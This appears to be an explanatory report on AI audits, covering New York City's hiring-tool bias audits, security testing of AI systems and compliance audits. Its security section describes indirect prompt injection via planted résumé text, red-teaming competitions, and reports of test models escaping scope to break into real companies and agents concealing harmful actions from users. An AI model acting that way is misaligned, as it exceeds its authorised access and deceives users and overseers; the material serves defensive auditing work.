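Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the other 9%. For one set of test data, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so a large enough sample would give impact ratios near 1 however the real tool behaved. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

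Pooled records are real, but an audit based on them may reveal little about the employer that publishes it. Suppose the invented employer's 1,800 applicants were pooled with 48,200 from the software company's other customers. If those 48,200 were half men and half women, and the screener advanced 30% of each group, the pooled impact ratio would be 0.99, although the ratio at this employer was 0.77. Readers of the real reports often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them.

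Some employers seem to have published the same analysis. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures. The law allows pooled data, which could explain this, but the researchers could not confirm the cause.

Comparing results over time was also difficult. Employers and auditors often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved a copy. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without a version number, readers could not tell whether an impact ratio had changed because the tool was different or because the applicants were.

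Despite these gaps, some companies made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. These cases come close to audit washing, because a job seeker would reasonably read "passed" as a finding that the tool is fair.

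### Employers that published nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers followed the law. About five months after it took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These rates are low for a city where surveys suggest that AI hiring tools are common, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may have posted its report somewhere hard to find, or sent its notices by email. It may also have broken the law, for example by using a covered tool without knowing about the law, or by commissioning an audit and keeping the results private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for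 this situation, in which outsiders can identify only the employers that comply, because they cannot tell why the others have posted nothing.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a low published ratio could help the plaintiff. The published audits therefore probably overrepresent good results, so nobody can use them to estimate how common bias is in the city's hiring software.

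The two studies' results seem to disagree largely because one figure counts ratios and the other counts audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8, while 53% of the audits in their own larger sample had at least one ratio below that level. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of having at least one below 0.8. Employers and critics could therefore each cite an accurate figure that supports their case.

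### How the city enforced the law

In the first two years of enforcement, the city relied almost entirely on complaints. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of DCWP, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. She described an "education-first approach" and said the agency had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

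The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, when DCWP received only two complaints about automated hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because complaints often failed to reach the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, puts the sample at only 12 calls, 3 of which got through correctly. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

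DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the sample Gerchick and colleagues studied.

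The gap between 1 and 17 suggests that DCWP's review was superficial. DLA Piper notes that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But the 17 are potential violations, and DCWP declined to investigate all of them fully. The 32 companies also came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review covered only employers that had published an audit.

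The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives it no such power. DCWP rarely took enforcement action of any kind, and it did not check afterwards that companies had fixed the problems.

In its response, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, track them centrally, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It refused to research why there were so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. These refusals matter because rejected applicants usually cannot tell whether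 the law covers the software used to assess them.

The agency has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (May 2026), he reported an authorised staff of 561, the highest in the agency's history, though only 409 of the posts were filled. He listed many enforcement actions, including settlements with delivery apps and fast-food franchises, but identified none as a case under Local Law 144. By October, his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools in preparation for closer scrutiny.

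The legal duties have changed less. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still described the same audit, publication and notice requirements. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. According to Hoodline, the office could not impose penalties itself.

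## How a security audit tests an AI system

A security auditor usually has to attack the system, because records of ordinary use, which a fairness auditor can often work from, don't show how the system would respond to attacks that nobody has tried. The auditor also inspects the defences, for example by checking who can change the prompt.

### The steps of the audit

The auditor and the system's owner first agree in writing on which systems the auditor may attack (the scope) and how (the rules of engagement). The rules cover permitted methods, dates, whose data the auditor may view, when to stop, and whom to call if something breaks. For the invented résumé screener, the agreement might allow attacks on a copy filled with made-up applicants and forbid any contact with the live database. The employer can't authorise all of this alone, so the auditor also needs permission from the software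 company and the firm that owns the language model.

A written scope may not be enough to keep a test within bounds when AI models do the attacking. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its records of tests in which models tried to break into software built for the tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on three occasions the models had reached the internet and broken into real companies, and that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed at the time. Fortune (2026) adds that the models' task was to retrieve a secret from another machine on the network. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Testers therefore need technical barriers, such as a network with no route to the internet, and someone to read the logs while the test runs.

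The auditor then lists the assets worth protecting and the routes an outsider could use to reach them. The screener's assets include applicants' personal details, the prompt and the accuracy of the scores. The routes include the upload form, the program that extracts text from files, recruiters' accounts and the developer's update process. The text of a résumé is also a route, because the language model may follow instructions planted in it.

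The auditor next lists the possible threats, including who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. For example, an applicant wants a higher score but can only upload documents, while a dishonest employee of the software company might be able to rewrite the prompt. The auditor then ranks the threats by likelihood and harm, since there is rarely time to test them all.

To confirm a successful attack, the auditor repeats it, compares the result with that of a harmless version of the same input, and finds out which component failed. For example, if a résumé with planted text gets a high score, the auditor has to check that the same résumé without the text does not.

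The report lists the exact version and settings tested, the number of attempts and successes, and the consequences. A flaw in widely used software may also get a public identifier and a severity score. If the flaw is in another company's product, auditors usually tell that company privately and publish later, to give it time to prepare a fix. AI tools now find flaws faster, which has shortened the wait. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for all others.

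### Testing the ordinary software

Most of an AI system is conventional software, so an attacker may not need to target the model. The auditor checks access rights, for example whether a recruiter can open applications to another department or a former employee can still log in. The auditor also checks for known flaws in dependencies, the outside code and models that the system relies on.

This check also covers suppliers' staff. In April 2026, a group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected companies because of its skill at hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a worker at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and found the model using details from a data breach at another company. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's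 own systems.

Connected services are another common weakness. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many it had reported privately were still unpatched in late November.

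The screener's main connected service is the applicant database. If the screener can read only the application it is scoring, a planted instruction can't make it reveal another applicant's address. If it can search the whole database, one successful instruction might expose every applicant's data. The auditor can check this permission without attacking the model.

### Attacks specific to AI

Auditors can use three public classifications as checklists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive and generative AI separately. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a software security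 foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and the 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first.

The screener falls under both halves of NIST's scheme because it uses a generative model for a predictive task. The table describes five classes of attack and a possible test for each.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Possible test on the screener |
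|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions (indirect prompt injection) | Puts commands into content that the system reads | Compare a résumé's scores with and without planted text |
| Data leakage | Gets the system to reveal its prompt, other people's details or its training data | Add fake applicants and look for their details in the output |
| Poisoned training data | Corrupts the examples from which a model learns | Check who can alter the data, and compare results before and after each update |
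| Evasion | Disguises an input so that the system misjudges it, without giving any commands | Reword a weak résumé without adding any qualifications |
| Model theft | Copies the model's files, or imitates the model from a large number of its answers | Check who can reach the files and whether limits on use work |

The relevant classes of attack depend on how the system works. Applicants could poison the screener only if the developer trained it on past applications or recruiters' decisions. Poisoning is hard to detect through black-box access, because a poisoned model may behave normally until it receives the input the attacker chose. Theft of the model's files concerns the firm that rents out the model, not the employer or the software company.

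Planted instructions are the most obvious threat to the screener, because strangers write everything it reads. Models differ greatly in how well they resist them. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a November 2026 paper, tested five models on synthetic documents with planted text. The attacks succeeded on average 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Four types of attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have worked much more often.

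### Attack success rate

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same résumé can get different scores on different runs. Auditors therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome they defined as a failure.

Suppose the software company has added a filter for hidden text since the first security audit, in which 12 of 40 weak résumés passed. The auditor now makes 200 attempts with new planted text. An attempt succeeds if the text makes the screener rank a weak résumé above a stronger one that had outranked it in every run without the text. Six attempts (3%) succeed. With so few successes, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 6.4%.

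An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each try has a 3% chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

The attacker therefore succeeds about 26% of the time, with a confidence interval of about 13% to 48%. The employer could limit each person to one application, but that would not limit the number of attackers. If 100 applicants each planted text once, about three would be expected to succeed, and the chance that at least one did would be about 95%.

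The tries may not be independent. Six of the auditor's 200 texts might work every time and the other 194 never. An applicant who copied one of the six from the internet would then succeed on the first try, but sending one of the others ten times would achieve nothing. The auditor can check for this by running each text several times and reporting how many different texts worked.

The rate also depends on what the auditor counts as a success. If only two of the six résumés also reached the threshold of 70, the auditor could report a rate of 3% for changed rankings or 1% for wrongly advanced applicants. Both would be correct, but the employer would need to know which measure the auditor had used.

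### Two public competitions

The largest tests of this kind are public competitions in which people attack AI agents (models that can take actions through other software). Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The 44 scenarios imitated real deployments, such as a medical assistant that must not disclose another patient's records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and participants made every model violate its policies. Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat.

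The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. The models violated policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten attempts.

A second competition tested only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a marketing email contained a planted instruction for an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

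The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Participants could try an attack before they submitted it for judging, so the overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer concealed the action from the user in only about half of those cases. A company concerned about the harmful action, whether or not the user notices it, should therefore use the 16% figure. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, but participants attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

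The judging method can also change the result. *INFUSE* (2026), another test of planted instructions, reported an attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when fixed rules were used.

Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person contributed every version of the most widely effective attack, which worked, with only small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who reuses attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is.

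Repeating an attack was no guarantee either. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed.

The competition's success rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while real attackers usually lack this information. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound, but only for attacks within a single turn of the conversation. The paper's co-authors included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

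### Whether newer models resist better

The two competitions can't show a trend, because their scenarios and definitions of success differed. Running the same attacks on successive models is more informative. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks from their competition. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

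This is a large improvement against known attacks. However, in the same paper, every model tested was much less resistant when more capable AI models devised the attacks. Progress has also been uneven within model families. In *INFUSE*, attacks had a success rate of 26.3% against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, but the rate was lowest against the small GPT-5-Nano, at 8.4%.

A fixed set of attacks therefore becomes an easier test over time. Gray Swan has run new rounds of its competition through August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another contest, lasting three weeks, with large prizes for attacks on production agents. The target includes the software that companies run around the model.

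### Penetration tests, red teams, bounties and control reviews

Organisations use several methods to test security, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Method | How it works | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Hired testers try to break into agreed systems in a fixed period | That particular routes in work, and how far an attacker could get | Routes that were out of scope or that the testers had no time to try |
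| Red teaming | A team pursues an attacker's goal by any permitted means | Whether an attacker with similar skill could reach the goal, and whether staff would notice | How many other weaknesses exist |
| Bug bounty | The owner pays outsiders who report valid flaws under published rules | That a flaw exists, including flaws that hired testers missed | What nobody tested, since participants choose their own targets |
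| Control review | An auditor inspects settings, permissions and records | Whether defences existed and operated throughout a period | Whether they would stop a skilled attacker |

The terms overlap in practice. AI companies often use "red teaming" for any attempt to make a model misbehave, including the public competitions, even when no staff are defending the system.

Control reviews and penetration tests work better together. For the screener, a control review might show that a manager had approved every change to the prompt over six months, which a one-week penetration test could not show. The penetration test might show that an outsider could change the prompt without approval. Either result alone would be misleading. Even if every attack in a penetration test fails, a different one might work.

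### The dispute over Cathedral

In October 2026 a bug bounty led to a public dispute over how serious a finding was and whether the testers had followed the rules. The testers worked for Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a now-defunct US government body. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that The Washington Post had reviewed. Cathedral wrote that its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

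Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held contact information for customers and partners and some basic user account records. But Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or users' conversations.

Cathedral called the breach a warning that flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security, and that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours therefore cover only the successful phase. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*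 (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day and found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice. This does not fully answer the accusation, because a researcher could view very little data and still fail to report some of their activity.

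Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request. According to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), he said the researchers had found significant problems. He thought the risk from connected third-party software was a difficult problem for companies in general, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

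The access that Anthropic confirmed supports Cathedral's narrower claim that suppliers' software had exposed confidential information, but it does not show that an attacker could have used that access to steal a model. Both companies had commercial reasons to present the episode favourably, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and Anthropic was weeks away from listing its shares. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that neither side had named the suppliers or the specific flaws, so outsiders could not check how serious the flaws were. Comparing a complete log of the agents' actions with Anthropic's own records could settle whether Cathedral had disclosed everything.

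## How a compliance audit checks a system and its operator against rules

A compliance auditor works mostly from records of what an AI system's operator did, comparing them with a law, a standard or the operator's own policy. The auditor may also test the system directly.

### From a rule to a testable criterion

Most rules are too general to test as written. Suppose an employer's hiring policy promises to tell applicants "in good time" that software will assess their résumés. The auditor has to decide which applicants the promise covers, what the notice must contain, how early the employer must send it, and which record would prove that it was sent. The criterion might be that, for every application the software scored between January and June, the mail log shows that the employer emailed the standard notice at least ten business days before the score.

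The auditor and the employer should agree on this wording before anyone looks at the log; otherwise the employer could argue for whichever reading it passes. The result can also depend on whether the rule comes from the law or from the employer's policy. New York City's Local Law 144 accepts a notice on the careers page, so the employer could comply with that law and still break its own stricter policy.

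### Whether the control could work

A control is a step an organisation takes to make sure it follows a rule. Here the control is a notice that the employer's recruitment software emails automatically. The auditor first examines the control's design by asking whether it would meet the criterion if it worked exactly as described. If the software sent the notice when a recruiter first opened an application, the design would fail, because the screener rejects most applicants before a recruiter sees them and those applicants would never get a notice.

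Auditors usually check the design by reading the written procedure and then following one or two real cases from start to finish, because the procedure may describe only what managers believe happens. They also look for ways around the control, such as a setting that lets a recruiter switch off the email for an urgent vacancy.

A well-designed control can still fail in use, so the auditor next tests whether it worked throughout the audit period. Accountants make the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, which cover technology companies' security controls. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers their operation over several months. Some AI developers already obtain SOC 2 reports, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence that such checks extend to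 company-wide governance or to whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

### Three missing notices

Suppose instead that the recruitment software sends the notice as soon as an application arrives, and the screener waits ten business days before scoring it. The screener scored 1,800 office applications between January and June. The auditor picks 60 of them at random, looks for each notice in the mail log, and finds that three applicants never got one.

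The auditor has to draw the sample from the list of scored applications. If the auditor drew it from the list of sent notices, every applicant in the sample would have a notice, and the test could not detect a missing one. The auditor should also check that the list of applications is complete, for example by comparing it with the rejection emails and the referrals to recruiters.

Before testing, auditors usually set a tolerable deviation rate, the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control. Suppose it is 5%. If 5% of all applicants had received no notice, the chance of finding no deviations in a random sample of 60 would be:

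(1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A clean sample would therefore have been good evidence that the true rate was below 5%. With three deviations, the auditor can't draw that conclusion. The sample rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 13.7%, or about 30 to 250 of the 1,800 applicants.

The auditor then looks for a cause. Perhaps all three people applied through an outside job board, and the software imports those applications without triggering the email. If 90 of the 1,800 applications came that way, none of those 90 applicants got the notice, and the employer can fix the problem by changing the design. If the three cases have nothing in common, the control may be unreliable for everyone, and the employer has much more to investigate.

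The tolerable rate only helps the auditor decide how far to rely on a control, and it is not a legal defence. If a statute entitled every applicant to a notice, the employer would have broken it at least three times.

Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. Financial auditors give an unqualified opinion when they find no serious problem, a qualified opinion when the problems are limited, and an adverse opinion when the problems are serious and widespread. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence declines to give an opinion. For the screener, a qualified opinion might state that the notice control operated from January to June, except for applications from the job board.

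A perfect result of 60 notices out of 60 would not show whether the screener is fair or secure. The screener advanced women from this same pool of 1,800 applicants at 0.77 times the rate of men, but the mail log does not record this. The log also would not show whether hidden text in a résumé can raise the résumé's score. The result would not show that applicants understood the notice either, because the criterion covers only whether the employer sent it. If the employer's policy also required a yearly bias test, the employer would comply by running the test, whatever it found, unless the policy set a limit on the result.

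### How the main regimes differ

The table compares four regimes under which someone checks an AI system or its operator against rules.

| Regime | Criterion | Auditor | Access | Opinion | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The standard's requirements for managing AI | Certification body hired by the organisation | Documents, records and interviews | Certificate granted or refused | Usually only the certificate |
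| EU AI Act, hiring systems | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The provider itself | Everything the provider holds | Provider's own declaration of conformity | Entry in an EU database |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform's duties under the Act, and any codes of conduct it has joined | Independent organisation hired by the platform | Relevant data and premises | Positive, positive with comments, or negative | Audit report and follow-up report, with redactions |
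| Illinois SB 315 | The Act's section on safety frameworks | Third party hired by the developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | Summary and redacted report |

**ISO/IEC 42001**, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and controls through which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers and must justify leaving out any of the standard's listed controls. The certification body first reviews the documents, then checks what the organisation does in practice, and returns every year during a three-year cycle. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, so it doesn't establish that any particular system is accurate, fair or secure. The software company behind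 the screener could hold one despite the 0.77 ratio if it had assessed the risk of bias and followed its own process for dealing with it.

The EU AI Act requires a provider (its term for a developer) to assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment. For most of them, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider does the assessment itself. According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an online guide, the provider must verify that it has a quality management system and technical documentation, and that the system's design, development and plan for monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. The provider must have all of this in place before the assessment begins.

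It is hard to call internal control an audit unless people outside the development team carry it out. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The EU's AI Office will also handle conformity assessments for certain systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The invented software company would assess its screener itself because it rents its model from an unrelated firm.

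*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed these duties. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. As Orrick explains, an Annex III system already on the market by the December 2027 deadline will have to meet the requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The software company could therefore keep selling an existing version of the screener to private employers without assessing it. The EU delayed the duties partly because technical standards were difficult to produce, and providers would otherwise have had to assess their systems before anyone had agreed on detailed criteria.

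Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The Act covers much more than AI, but the audit checks duties that apply to recommendation algorithms and automated moderation. The auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell any in the following 12, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

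Of the four regimes, Article 37 has the most specific rules about what must follow a bad result. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor has to recommend measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report, in which it either commits to those measures or explains why it refuses and what it will do instead. It must publish both the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion about a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform can receive a negative opinion even if most of its practices passed.

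### The new state laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would not apply to the invented employer or the software company, though it might apply to the firm whose model they use.

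From January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone create a biological weapon. Every year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The audit covers the framework's procedures for identifying and responding to serious incidents, but not the developer's separate duty to report those incidents to the state.

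The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copy documents. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but could make the auditor's work difficult to check later.

The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

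On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but create no new duty to undergo an audit (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The first gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under that law will be relevant evidence, but it won't settle the case.

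The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. Auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. Their reports must also disclose anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access, which would have helped readers of New York City's hiring audits.

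An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects these laws to lead to more audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Two audits of operators

Public bodies also conduct compliance audits. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published the results of voluntary audits of companies that supplied AI recruitment tools. Some tools allowed recruiters to filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, often without a lawful basis. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Some companies had collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. The ICO made nearly 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least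 in part.

These audits revealed more about fairness than a check of notices would have, because UK data protection law requires organisations to handle personal data fairly and keep it accurate.

The New York State Comptroller's 2026 audit of the New York City government's use of AI examined whether the city had the controls it needed. It followed up on a 2023 audit of four city agencies, including the police and education departments, which had found the city's AI governance incomplete and ad hoc. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city had only partly implemented the 2023 recommendations by April 2026. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards, and no formal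 process for the public to raise concerns.

Some of the risk assessments were voluntary, and agencies reported their own tools. An auditor can't overcome this weakness in the controls' design by taking a larger sample, because the sample would be drawn from a list that leaves out any tool no agency has reported.

The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A record number doesn't show that the inventory is complete, since the number would also rise if agencies used more tools. The City Council had required a new office to evaluate the tools and handle complaints by June. City Hall said it had budgeted for six positions, but by early September it had announced nothing further about the office's work, Route Fifty reported.

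### Complying with a poor standard

The main objection to compliance audits is that an organisation can comply with a standard that is too weak to protect anyone. A weak audit can then make a poorly tested system look credible, which is known as audit washing. Jin and colleagues' study of DNA analysis software shows that an organisation can do this without lying.

The study covers five audit reports from four forensic laboratories. All five audits complied with ASB 018, a US standard from 2020, when the researchers interpreted its requirements as permissively as they plausibly could. But when they compared the audits with the standard's stated aims, they found gaps at every stage.

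Much of the problem came from vague verbs in the standard. A laboratory must "address" the software's accuracy and, separately, "evaluate" the information that analysts enter, but it doesn't have to measure how analysts' mistakes affect accuracy. Two of the laboratories tested the software with the true number of contributors to each DNA sample, which analysts don't know in real cases and often estimate wrongly. In one New York City audit that used analysts' estimates, they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples with five contributors, and the software missed some true contributors as a result.

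The laboratories also didn't set clear limits for acceptable performance in advance. In tests at Maryland's police laboratory, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors, but the laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected". No laboratory used the failures it observed in the five audits to rule out types of sample for which the software was unreliable, although audits under the standard were meant to do this. Such limits can affect whether courts admit the results. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. In another case, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

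The study's researchers could find only five such reports, though they estimate that there may be about 100 in the US. Three of the five predate the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. The study is therefore good evidence of what the standard permits, but it can't reliably show how often laboratories take advantage of it.

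The Illinois law may have a similar weakness. The auditor has to judge whether a developer has "substantially" complied and which deviations are "material", but the Act defines neither word. Developers also write the frameworks that auditors will judge them against, so a developer could comply more easily by promising less. Similarly, if the invented employer changed its policy to promise notice to applicants only "where practicable", the three missing notices might no longer count as deviations.

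### Making promises checkable

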